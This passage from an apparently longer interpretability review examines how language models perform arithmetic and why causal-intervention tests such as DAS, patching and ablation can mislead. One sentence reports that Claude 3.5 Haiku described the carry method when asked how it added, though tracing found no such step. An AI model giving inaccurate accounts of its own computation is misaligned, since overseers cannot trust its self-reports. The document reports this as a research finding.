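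Replacing whole states avoids the problem of choosing directions. The partner problem "a = 2 + b, b = 4 + 1" also has the answer 7, but has b = 5. If the model carries b forward as a separate value, putting the partner's states into the first problem should give 1 + 5 = 6, an answer that neither problem has. Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer, at every layer. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the input digit that differed between the two problems produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

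This is strong evidence that the model does not carry b by itself through those five tokens. It doesn't rule out that they carry the finished answer, because both problems have the same answer. When the partner had the same first number but a different answer, the model gave the partner's answer in 8% of pairs, mostly because of the "=" sign just before the answer position. Some information that depends on the inputs may therefore arrive slightly before the answer position, though the effect is weak.

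In these problems, the input digits kept affecting the answer from their own positions until about layer 23 of 28. So the model combines them late, much as Darade and Thorat's networks combine N, B and D at the output. It is still unclear whether the model then computes b as a separate step. After layer 22, replacing the whole state at the token just before the answer with the partner problem's state gave the predicted 1 + 5 pattern in 26% of pairs that differed in the second digit of the equation for b, and in 6% of those that differed in the first. The replacement state may contain the partner's b, or only the partner's digit, not yet added.

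## Answers assembled from many partial results at once

A network might get the right answer without ever holding a definite value for any intermediate step. Many components can each raise the scores of a whole set of possible answers, and the network then gives the answer with the highest total. No single component holds the result or an exact intermediate value. Such a network violates the assumption of discrete values even if it never makes a mistake.

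### How scores add up

A transformer can easily work this way because its layers only add to the residual stream. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons, in which neuron n writes a fixed vector $v_n$ with strength $a_n$. Leaving aside the rescaling before the unembedding, each neuron therefore adds its own amount to the score of every token t:

$$s(t) = \sum_n a_n\,(v_n \cdot u_t) + \text{contributions of other components},$$

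where $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for t. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so a modest lead in the total is enough to make one answer very likely.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, proposed that language models do arithmetic like this, with what they call a "bag of heuristics". Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. To see how such rules can single out 158, we can add three more of the kinds they describe (chosen here for illustration) and give a number one point for each rule it fits:

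| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | Tens digit 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Of the numbers from 0 to 999, 31 fit the narrowest rule and 500 fit the widest. Only 158 fits all four.

### What removals and swaps should do

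If each rule adds 5 to the scores of the numbers that fit it, 158 has a probability of about 90%. Removing one rule has these effects:

| Rule removed | Numbers tied for first place | Probability of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 158 alone | 90% |
| 150 to 180 | 58, 158, 258 and so on up to 958 | 9% |
| Even | 153, 158 | 45% |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 150, 152, 154, 156, 158 | 18% |
| Tens digit 5 | 158, 168, 178 | 26% |

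When one rule is removed, the likely errors still have every property that the remaining rules supply, so they are not random. Because many rules overlap in a real model, removing one may make the right answer less probable without changing which answer is most probable.

If one location instead held the result as a discrete variable, averaging out the activity there would remove all information about the result, and the wrong answers should have no particular relation to the right one.

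The predicted results of swaps differ even more clearly. Suppose an experimenter takes activity from a problem with the answer 243 and swaps only the part for the approximate range into a problem with the answer 158. The range part now favours 240 to 270, while the other three rules still favour numbers that end in 58, so the network should answer 258, which is neither problem's own answer. Swapping a discrete result would give 243, and swapping an irrelevant location would leave 158.

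An experimenter can also weaken a component gradually. For any two candidates x and y,

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p(y)} = s(x) - s(y).$$

If a component adds directly to the scores, weakening it changes them linearly. If it encodes a discrete variable, the scores should stay nearly constant until the activity crosses into the region for another value, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays. The top answer changes abruptly in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

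### The bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues released their study in October 2024 and revised it in 2025. They examined Llama3-8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They had not fine-tuned any of these models on arithmetic. Each prompt combined two numbers from 0 to 300 by addition, subtraction, multiplication or whole-number division. Every number, including the answer, was a single token.

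To find the relevant parts of the model, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP or attention head at a time with its output on another, random prompt, such as "21+17=", and measured how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. Only a few attention heads mattered (six each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication). These heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer.

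The researchers then replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity and measured the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. On a scale where 0 means that every component is averaged out and 1 is the intact model, the circuit reached 0.96. They call this measure faithfulness, but Pîslar and colleagues use that word for a different measure, IIA within groups. The 0.96 result shows that the circuit contains nearly everything the task needs, but it would be just as high if the circuit worked in discrete steps.

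Most of the MLP neurons were unnecessary too. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the 16 layers where the answer takes shape. The important neurons differed between operators, so the study treats each operator separately, with 3,200 neurons apiece. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for every pair of numbers, they found recognisable patterns:

| Type of heuristic | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama3-8B |
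|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Sums from 240 to 270, with 254 and 255 raised most |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8, with 192 and 384 raised most |
| Pattern | The digits fit a template | Sums with tens digit 6, with 164 and 163 raised most |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Subtractions such as 40 − 40, with 0 raised most |
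| Multi-result (division only) | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Neurons of this type might raise 4, 5 and 7 |

Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't directly make plausible answers more likely. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that these neurons supply features for later layers.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of heuristic. For a heuristic that covers k prompts, it took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active (or contributed most to the right answer) and required at least 60% of them to fit the heuristic. This test is strict for narrow heuristics but lenient for broad ones. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron with no preference would reach about 50% on that heuristic. There are also many possible heuristics, including 83 remainder classes for each of the two numbers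 and the result. The 91% figure therefore shows that most of these neurons respond to some simple numerical property, but it is weaker evidence of how precisely they follow it.

Nikankin and colleagues also removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on prompts that did not fit it. A partial drop would be expected if the model adds scores from overlapping rules. They add that some neurons do not respond to every prompt their rule covers, which also limits the drop.

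In another experiment, they chose neurons for each prompt from the heuristics that the prompt fits. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number from heuristics that the prompt doesn't fit. This confirms that one can predict which neurons matter from the numbers in the prompt alone. But neurons from heuristics that don't fit are presumably less active on the prompt, so zeroing them changes less whatever the underlying mechanism is. It would be more specific evidence for the bag of heuristics if the wrong answers kept the properties that the remaining heuristics supply, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

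The study's explanation of the model's mistakes has weaker support. The researchers used 50 prompts the model answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly to test whether it fails when too few heuristics apply. The prompts it got wrong had more associated neurons on average, but together those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. This fits a mechanism of adding scores, though a lower score for the right answer is nearly the definition of a mistake in any model.

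The other three models gave similar results, although Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J solved only 30% and 23% of the additions. Checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training showed no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier exact procedure. At every stage examined, removing 25 associated neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Later work has treated the finding as established, at least in outline. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) builds on it and also cites Du and colleagues, who report a small set of neurons that matter much more for arithmetic than for other abilities. The main dispute is about how the heuristics are organised. A late neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could detect that range directly from the two numbers, or it could read a result that earlier layers have already computed. In the second case, much of the bag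 of heuristics would be the last stage of a more orderly calculation, turning a finished value into scores for tokens.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, adds two-digit numbers. They replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from features, each of which responds to a usually recognisable pattern. They then traced which features influence the answer. The substitute only approximates the MLPs, so the paths it shows may be incomplete.

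For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum by combining features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 into a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The feature that combines the last digits works like an entry in a memorised addition table.

Neither path alone gives 95, because many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. But numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. In general, the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

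The model adds 36 and 59 without the carry used in written addition. A person adds 6 and 9, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. The model's approximate path needs no separate carry, because the combined size of 36 and 59 already includes it. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the written method, including the carried 1. They found no such step when they traced its computation, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence that it computes a discrete intermediate value.

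The researchers also swapped part of the calculation in a less obvious setting, a citation in which the model had to predict the year a journal volume came out. The model used the same last-digit feature to add the volume number to a year ending in 9. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the model combines separate partial results. This is one example, so it doesn't show how often such swaps work.

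### Swapping one digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested mixed answers on a larger scale. They propose that language models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of a result. In Llama 3 8B, they looked for the neurons whose activity best distinguishes additions within one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then swapped these neurons in layers 15 or 16 to 24 between two prompts. In one example, the base prompt was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source prompt was 261 + 512 = 773. Swapping the units group changed the answer to 573, as predicted.

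Over 200 pairs of additions per test, the swap made the model give the expected mixed answer at these rates:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

For subtraction, the rates ranged from 7.5% to 64%. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several cut-offs for which neurons to include. Even so, a mixed answer would almost never appear by accident, since the intact model assigns it very little probability.

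The swaps were also imprecise. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the base answer fell by 79 points. The expected mixed answer gained 31 points, and the six other combinations of base and source digits gained 18 together. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers that don't combine the two prompts' digits. If the model stored the units digit as a clean discrete variable, nearly all of the lost probability would have gone to the expected answer. The shortfall could also have arisen because the group left out some units neurons, which would continue to favour the old digit.

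Nearly all of these experiments used sums without carries. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The first sum has a carry, from 7 + 5. If the units group passed the carry on, as in written addition, the answer should become 582, and if it held only a digit, the answer should become 572. Averaged over 200 pairs, answers without the carry gained much more probability than answers with it, so the model probably handles the carry elsewhere.

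The result is also relevant to the two-path account. Among numbers ending in 2, 582 is the closest to 578, so a precise size estimate near 578 would favour 582 over 572, even though 582 gained less. Llama 3 8B may represent the tens digit more definitely than "approximate size" suggests, or its estimate may be too rough to favour either number much. The two studies used different models and numbers of different lengths, so each account could be right about the model it describes.

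Llama's ordinary mistakes also look like a combination of correct and incorrect parts. When researchers had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at once, its wrong answers tended to be close to the right one in their digits but not in value. This pattern is expected if one digit is wrong and the others are right, but it is hard to explain if the model has only a single, slightly wrong estimate of the total.

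Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit groups. In a small exploratory analysis, they found a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group and a neuron for even results in the units group. Some heuristics can't fit this scheme, because divisibility by 8 depends on a number's last three digits together and the range from 150 to 180 covers several tens digits. The groups are also much larger than the set Nikankin and colleagues found. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to a digit group, compared with the 1.5% that were enough to produce the answer.

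### Addition as rotation on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, gives a rival account in which a single shape represents the sum. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the model's representation of a number n with nine quantities, which are n itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A fixed matrix maps these quantities into the residual stream. With only one circle, the points would lie on an ordinary helix, so they call the shape a generalised helix.

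To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a prompt and then put back the original number's state, or an approximation of it. At the best layer, the full state raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. A reconstruction from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the nine quantities capture most of what the model uses about each number in addition. The nine quantities worked less well in three of five other tasks, including whole-number division.

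The proposed method of adding is called the Clock algorithm. Moving the hand of a clock from 3 by another 4 hours brings it to 7, and similarly the model would turn each circle by the amount for the second number. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the steps are:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
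3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the score of the answer.

The evidence for the third step is indirect because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the rotation itself. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 fit the helix for a + b increasingly well, and most of their influence on the answer passes through later components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods that operate together, and that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

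Even if the model builds the helix for a + b, its last stage may still work by adding scores. Suppose each circle gives a number t a score according to how close it is to the sum S:

$$s(t) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi (t - S)}{T}.$$

For S = 95, the number 95 gets the maximum score of 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.1, because they are on the opposite side of the circle with period 2. The numbers 85 and 105 score 3.8, because they share 95's last digit and differ only slightly from it on the largest circle. If all four circles had equal weight, noise would therefore cause errors of ten more often than errors of one. The number 195 would also score exactly 4, and only the straight part of the helix could separate it from 95.

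Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found waves of this kind in the output scores of a GPT-2-XL model they had fine-tuned on addition. For 15 + 93, an MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while other components raised the scores of numbers near 108. Adding the five strongest waves in the final scores was enough to pick out 108. Between layers 20 and 30, a logit lens rarely showed the exact answer but often showed a number within 10 of it. One would expect such approximate predictions if partial results accumulate, although the plain logit lens is often unreliable in middle layers.

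The helix and the bag of heuristics may describe many of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the helix's circle with period 5 would seem to follow a rule about remainders after dividing by 5, and one that responds to the straight part would seem to follow a rule about ranges. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Some heuristics, such as the one for identical operands, are harder to describe with circles.

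The accounts disagree about whether the late neurons share a common source. If they all read one representation of the sum, replacing it should make every late heuristic switch to the new result at once. If each neuron instead works out its own property from the two numbers, no replacement at an earlier location should have this effect. The swaps that Feucht and colleagues made just after layer 18 favour a shared source in Llama-3.1-8B, but not necessarily a discrete sum, because they replaced the results for all the periods together.

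### When the parts are variables themselves

A defender of causal models could reply that partial results are variables too. The calculation of 36 + 59 can be written as

$$U = (a + b) \bmod 10, \qquad M \approx a + b, \qquad \text{answer} = \text{the number ending in } U \text{ that is closest to } M.$$

This is a valid causal model with two parallel variables. It predicts that replacing only U with its value from a sum of 53 should change the answer from 95 to 93, and that replacing only M should change it to 55. If such swaps worked reliably, the experiments would have refuted written addition as an account of how the network adds, but not the use of intermediate variables.

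The reply is strongest for the last digit. U has ten separate values, and the change from 1995 to 1998 is what one would expect if later computation depends only on which value is present. The reply is weaker for the size of the sum, because M could take any value in a range, which causal abstraction allows but the assumption of discrete values does not. M may also depend on more than the sum. The features that Anthropic's researchers traced respond to pairs such as "near 36 and near 60", so 36 + 59 and 48 + 47 could lead to slightly different estimates of 95. One could test this by swapping the approximate path between the two prompts. If M represents the sum as a discrete value, the swap should leave the probabilities of all the answers practically unchanged.

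The reply is harder to apply to the full bag of heuristics, which has so many parts. A causal model with one variable for each of the 3,200 neurons might predict the answers well, but it would hardly be shorter than the layers it describes. Grouping the neurons by type gives fewer variables, but the groups overlap because one neuron can follow several heuristics. Swapping the activations of the group for even results would then also change some neurons in the group for a particular range. And if neurons don't respond to some of the prompts their heuristic covers, knowing that a result is even isn't enough to predict how strongly the group will respond.

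The digit groups of Baeumel and colleagues are a compromise that uses three variables for a three-digit result. So far, this three-variable model predicts Llama 3 8B's answer after a swap in about 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the digit and the operation. To compare it directly with a model that adds graded scores, researchers would need to use both to predict the results of the same swaps, including the probability of each wrong answer.

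## Telling a false assumption from a faulty test

After a swap, a model with three variables, one per digit, correctly predicts Llama 3 8B's sums in roughly a third to two thirds of cases. The misses could mean that Llama doesn't use three such variables, or that the swap left out some of the right neurons. Most tests of step-by-step hypotheses are ambiguous in this way. A test can fail because an assumption is false or because the experimenter looked in the wrong layer, and it can succeed because the search was flexible enough to fit almost any network.

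The table covers seven common outcomes, using three-number addition with P = X + Y.

| Outcome | Assumption it counts against | Other possible causes | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA slopes over several layers | Definite completion | Prompts finish at different layers; the alignment is poor in the middle layers | Follow single prompts through the layers |
| No site has a high IIA | Any of the four, or the whole algorithm | Wrong layer or token; nonlinear code; too few dimensions; too little training; a different order of addition | Swap a known input with the same method; swap whole states; test Y + Z and X + Z |
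| High IIA only in a large subspace | None directly | The subspace holds X and Y unadded; the search has fitted its training pairs | Swap X alone; test on new sums; repeat in an untrained network |
| A probe reads P, but patching it has no effect | Sole route, for that site | The network uses P elsewhere or earlier; the probe does the addition; later layers restore the value | Swap the whole state there and at other positions |
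| The output moves only part of the way | Sole route, or discrete values | The patch misses part of P; some prompts move fully and others not at all | Swap the whole state; look at each prompt separately |
| Swaps work only at several sites together | Sole route, for any one of the sites | The sites hold copies of P, or one holds X and another Y | Fill the sites from different source prompts |
| Ablation has no effect | Sole route, for the ablated part | Other components compensate; each layer does only a small share of the work | Ablate the suspected backups too; freeze later components; vary the strength |

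Several of these controls involve swapping the whole state at a site, which needs no training. This usually carries Z over too, but it can't change Z if both prompts have the same one, as with "2+3+4" as the base and "5+1+4" as the source. If swapping the whole state moves the answer only halfway from 9 to 10, some information about X and Y must reach the answer by another path. If it moves the answer all the way to 10 but swapping a set of learned directions moves it only halfway, the directions are incomplete. The whole-state swap can't show whether the site holds P or the finished answer, because 10 is also the source prompt's answer.

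None of the four assumptions limits how many dimensions P may occupy, so a large subspace doesn't contradict any of them. It does make success easier. Let Δ be the difference between two prompts' states and w the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. If the output responds roughly linearly, swapping k randomly chosen dimensions out of d moves it on average by

$$\frac{k}{d}\,w^\top \Delta,$$

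so a random half of the dimensions carries half of the effect of everything that differs between the prompts. An experimenter who finds P in half of a layer has to show that the same subspace leaves Z behind.

When a swap works only if both sites are swapped together, filling the two sites from different prompts shows why. For example, the base prompt could be "2+3+4", with the first site's state taken from "5+1+6" and the second's from "2+7+1". If the first site holds X and the second holds Y, the answer will be 5 + 7 + 4 = 16. If both sites hold copies of P, the copies will have different values (6 and 9), and an answer of 16 would be surprising.

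### Looking in the wrong place or in the wrong form

P may exist only for a few layers, between the layer that finishes computing it and the layer that uses it, so a search over every fifth layer can miss it. It can also be at an unexpected token. In Shalev Merin's Qwen experiments, the country mattered at the city's name and had almost no effect at the end of the prompt. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and "2+3+4=" has six tokens, which gives 72 sites, few enough to swap the whole state at every one.

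A distributed alignment search (DAS) can miss a discrete sum if it searches too few dimensions. Suppose a network stores the sum P on circles with the periods that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. Period 2 needs one dimension, because whole numbers land on only two opposite points of the circle, and each of the other five periods needs two. A DAS limited to one or two dimensions could replace part of this code and leave the rest unchanged, producing an inconsistent mix of P's old and new values.

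Too little training shows up in the scores. If interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is low even on the pairs that DAS trained on, either the search got stuck or the site doesn't hold the variable. Running the search from more starting points may help distinguish the two. If IIA is high on those pairs but low on new ones, the rotation overfitted the training pairs. Neither pattern is evidence about the order in which the network works.

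A network can also work in strict sequence but take the steps in a different order. If it computes Y + Z and then adds X, it satisfies all four assumptions for the intermediate variable Y + Z but fails every test for X + Y.

The hardest case is a nonlinear code. For example, in a plane with two coordinates, the angle might encode P and the distance from the centre Z. Swapping either coordinate, or any other single direction, changes both quantities, and swapping the whole plane swaps Z along with P. No rotation can separate them, but changing to polar coordinates would, which is a good reason to want more flexible maps than DAS allows.

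### The carry that swaps could not control

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) encountered most of these possibilities at once. The study examined Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it wrote out additions of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of its later training. The intermediate variable was the carry, the 0 or 1 that passes from one column to the next.

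For the swaps, Dalton used pairs of problems with opposite carries into a chosen column but the same answer digit in the previous column. For example, 3 + 4 and 8 + 9 both put a 7 in the units column, but only the second carries a 1. Exchanging the carry should therefore change exactly one digit of the answer. The table compares the first checkpoint, taken after supervised fine-tuning, with the final model.

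| Test | First checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the incoming carry at the end of the prompt (always guessing the majority gives 57%) | 71% | 74% |
| Boundless DAS: exact predicted answer on new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Boundless DAS: all other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |
| Patching eight tokens at layer 27: exact predicted answer | 0% | 0% |

The learned subspaces took up about half of the layer's 4,096 dimensions but still failed. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction did no better than pushing it in random directions.

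With no successes in 64 pairs, the true rate is below about 5% at 95% confidence, so sampling error can't explain the zeros. Dalton lists several other explanations that the experiments can't exclude. The carry may be spread over many tokens or layers, or the model may encode it nonlinearly. The search may have used the wrong locations or optimised badly. Boundless DAS covered only layers 7, 15, 23 and 31. The carry may also be the wrong abstraction for what the model does.

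The null result is even weaker as evidence against a discrete carry because the probe may be doing the addition itself. A column carries when its digits, plus any carry into it, add up to 10 or more, so a score of 71% to 74% may reflect partial copies of the digits.

Second, the model had written its working down. Replacing eight tokens late in the network leaves the earlier text in place, and later layers can read the carry from it. Another of Dalton's experiments supports this. Blocking attention to the sentence that applied a carry disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random sentence. Also blocking the preceding sentence, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the final model significantly more than blocking a random pair, although other digits changed too. When Dalton supplied ten complete but wrong solutions, the first checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all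 ten times and the final model seven times, so the written text certainly matters.

The study is good evidence that the carry does not pass only through the eight patched tokens, but weak evidence about whether Olmo has a discrete carry at all. A useful next control would be to run the same search on one of the digits in the column. If that search also failed, the problem would be the method.

### Components that compensate for an ablation

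A missing effect is even harder to interpret after ablation, because the rest of the network can make up for what the experimenter removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model during factual recall caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would be an obvious explanation for such redundancy.

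*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads across several model families. The repair was usually partial and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes overshot the original effect. Part of it came from the final rescaling step, which can enlarge the remaining contributions when one is removed. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

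The size of the problem is clearest in indirect object identification, a well-studied task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and three attention heads contribute heavily to that prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that "Mary" normally scores 2.57 higher than "John", and that ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. The change is small because eight backup heads take over, so this test alone would wrongly suggest that the three heads hardly matter. Removing the backup heads together with the three does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

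To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effects grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looks only at the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, that figure fell from 94% to 40%, slightly worse than chance. After removing the main heads, they froze the selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, which sharply reduced the lead.

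Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on in such cases. They asked four language models whether statements were true and identified one or two neurons per model that carried over half of the effect. Then they varied the signal in those neurons by degrees, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one. Within this range, the contribution of a later component r followed a straight line,

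$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the component always opposes the main neurons, so removing their signal also removes the opposition. Of 81 later components, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. These proportions may not hold more widely, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words for truth or falsity.

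Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main component is removed, so a search of the intact model can't be guaranteed to find every backup. Varying the strength of an ablation distinguishes a dormant backup from a component that was already opposing the signal. The dormant backup's response should stay flat and then rise, while the opposing component's changes in proportion to the ablation. Evidence from Ahmad and colleagues suggests that many real backups aren't dormant. On the name task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that their intervention could reach followed the proportional pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

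A gradual computation can produce the same null result without any backup. Suppose a value starts at 0 and each of five layers closes half of the remaining gap to X + Y = 5. The value after the last layer is 4.84. Skipping any one layer leaves it at 4.69, which still rounds to 5. An ablation that doesn't change the answer could therefore mean that definite completion is false. Researchers can check this by looking at the probabilities and by skipping several layers together.

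### Maps that fit any algorithm

A nonlinear code is a good reason to replace the rotation in DAS with something more flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on flexibility, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all strings of text can.
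- No two inputs ever lead to the same state in any layer, so each state still identifies its input.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to every variable in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. Each of the 1,000 prompts produces a different state in a layer. An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table that matches each state to its prompt and writes the right value of P into a few new coordinates. After a swap, the new coordinates form a combination that no prompt produces, such as P = 6 from one prompt and everything else from "2+3+4". The map can translate this combination back into any unused state, and it uses one that makes the later layers output 10. The map therefore does the addition, and the network only has to provide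 distinguishable states.

Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice, using invertible neural networks as the maps. In a task that involves comparing two pairs of objects, tests with rotations had detected the comparisons in the early layers but mostly not by the third. With the flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer pointed to particular layers. The most complex maps scored over 80% even in a network with random weights.

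They then used the name task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was the order of the names in the sentence. Flexible maps reached a perfect score in untrained models of every size. They also aligned the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models with the algorithm, although these models never learned the task. With rotations, by contrast, the largest model's score rose during training roughly as its accuracy on the task did.

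The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but training may not find one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. Their other maps had passed the test on new examples, so holding out pairs of prompts is too weak a check. For addition, a stronger check would hold out whole values, such as every prompt in which X + Y is 7 or 12.

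DAS with rotations can't build a lookup table of this kind, so the result doesn't undermine it. But the result means that restricting DAS to rotations is itself an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues think their results favour linear codes, but say they can't justify that intuition formally. They also note that rotations sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn some of the task.

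### Directions that do more than the network does

Even a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. Weights that behave this way are

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The network passes x to the output through $h_3$ alone, because $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is zero for every input. If we swap the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, with x = 1 in the base and x = 3 in the source, the two states differ by 2 along $h_1$. Half of that difference, 1, is added to each of the two neurons, so $h_2$ becomes 1 and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The swap therefore produces the source's output, even though neither neuron normally affects the output.

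The paper recommends removing the disconnected part of a direction and repeating the swap. In this example, only $h_2$ remains, and it is zero on both inputs, so the effect vanishes. If most of the effect had survived, that would have been evidence against an illusion. A second check is to compare how much the two parts of the direction vary over ordinary inputs.

In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply (Geiger is an author of both papers). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the two sides disagree about whether a dormant pathway correctly explains a case found in a real model. Whether such a direction counts as a mistake depends partly on the claim. The direction does control the output, so it would be useful to someone who wants to steer the network. But it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally gets from x to the answer, which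 is what hypotheses about steps try to describe.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a simpler reference, the effect of swapping the whole state at the same site. They noticed that swapping along a learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole state does. Suppose the output is the sum of two coordinates, and between two prompts the first rises by 3 and the second falls by 2. Swapping both changes the output by 1, and swapping only the first changes it by 3. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state always add, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

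The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the probability of the target answer rises, which favours directions of this kind. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz took positive and negative versions of film reviews and swapped the layer 10 state at one verb, both from positive to negative and from negative to positive. On average, swapping the whole state moved the output by 9% of the full change between the two versions, and swapping along a single DAS direction moved it by 86%. Across six small models, the DAS direction moved the output significantly further than the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At the last state before the output, a loss whose target is the full change, with a penalty for overshooting, brought DAS to within about 3% of the full change.

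IIA can miss this excess because it counts an answer as right no matter how far the score overshoots. The comparison also has to cover the right part of the network. In the three-neuron example, swapping all the neurons changes the output from 1 to 3, just as swapping along the misleading direction does. Swapping only $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full leaves the output unchanged, so only that comparison reveals the problem.

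### Networks whose steps are known

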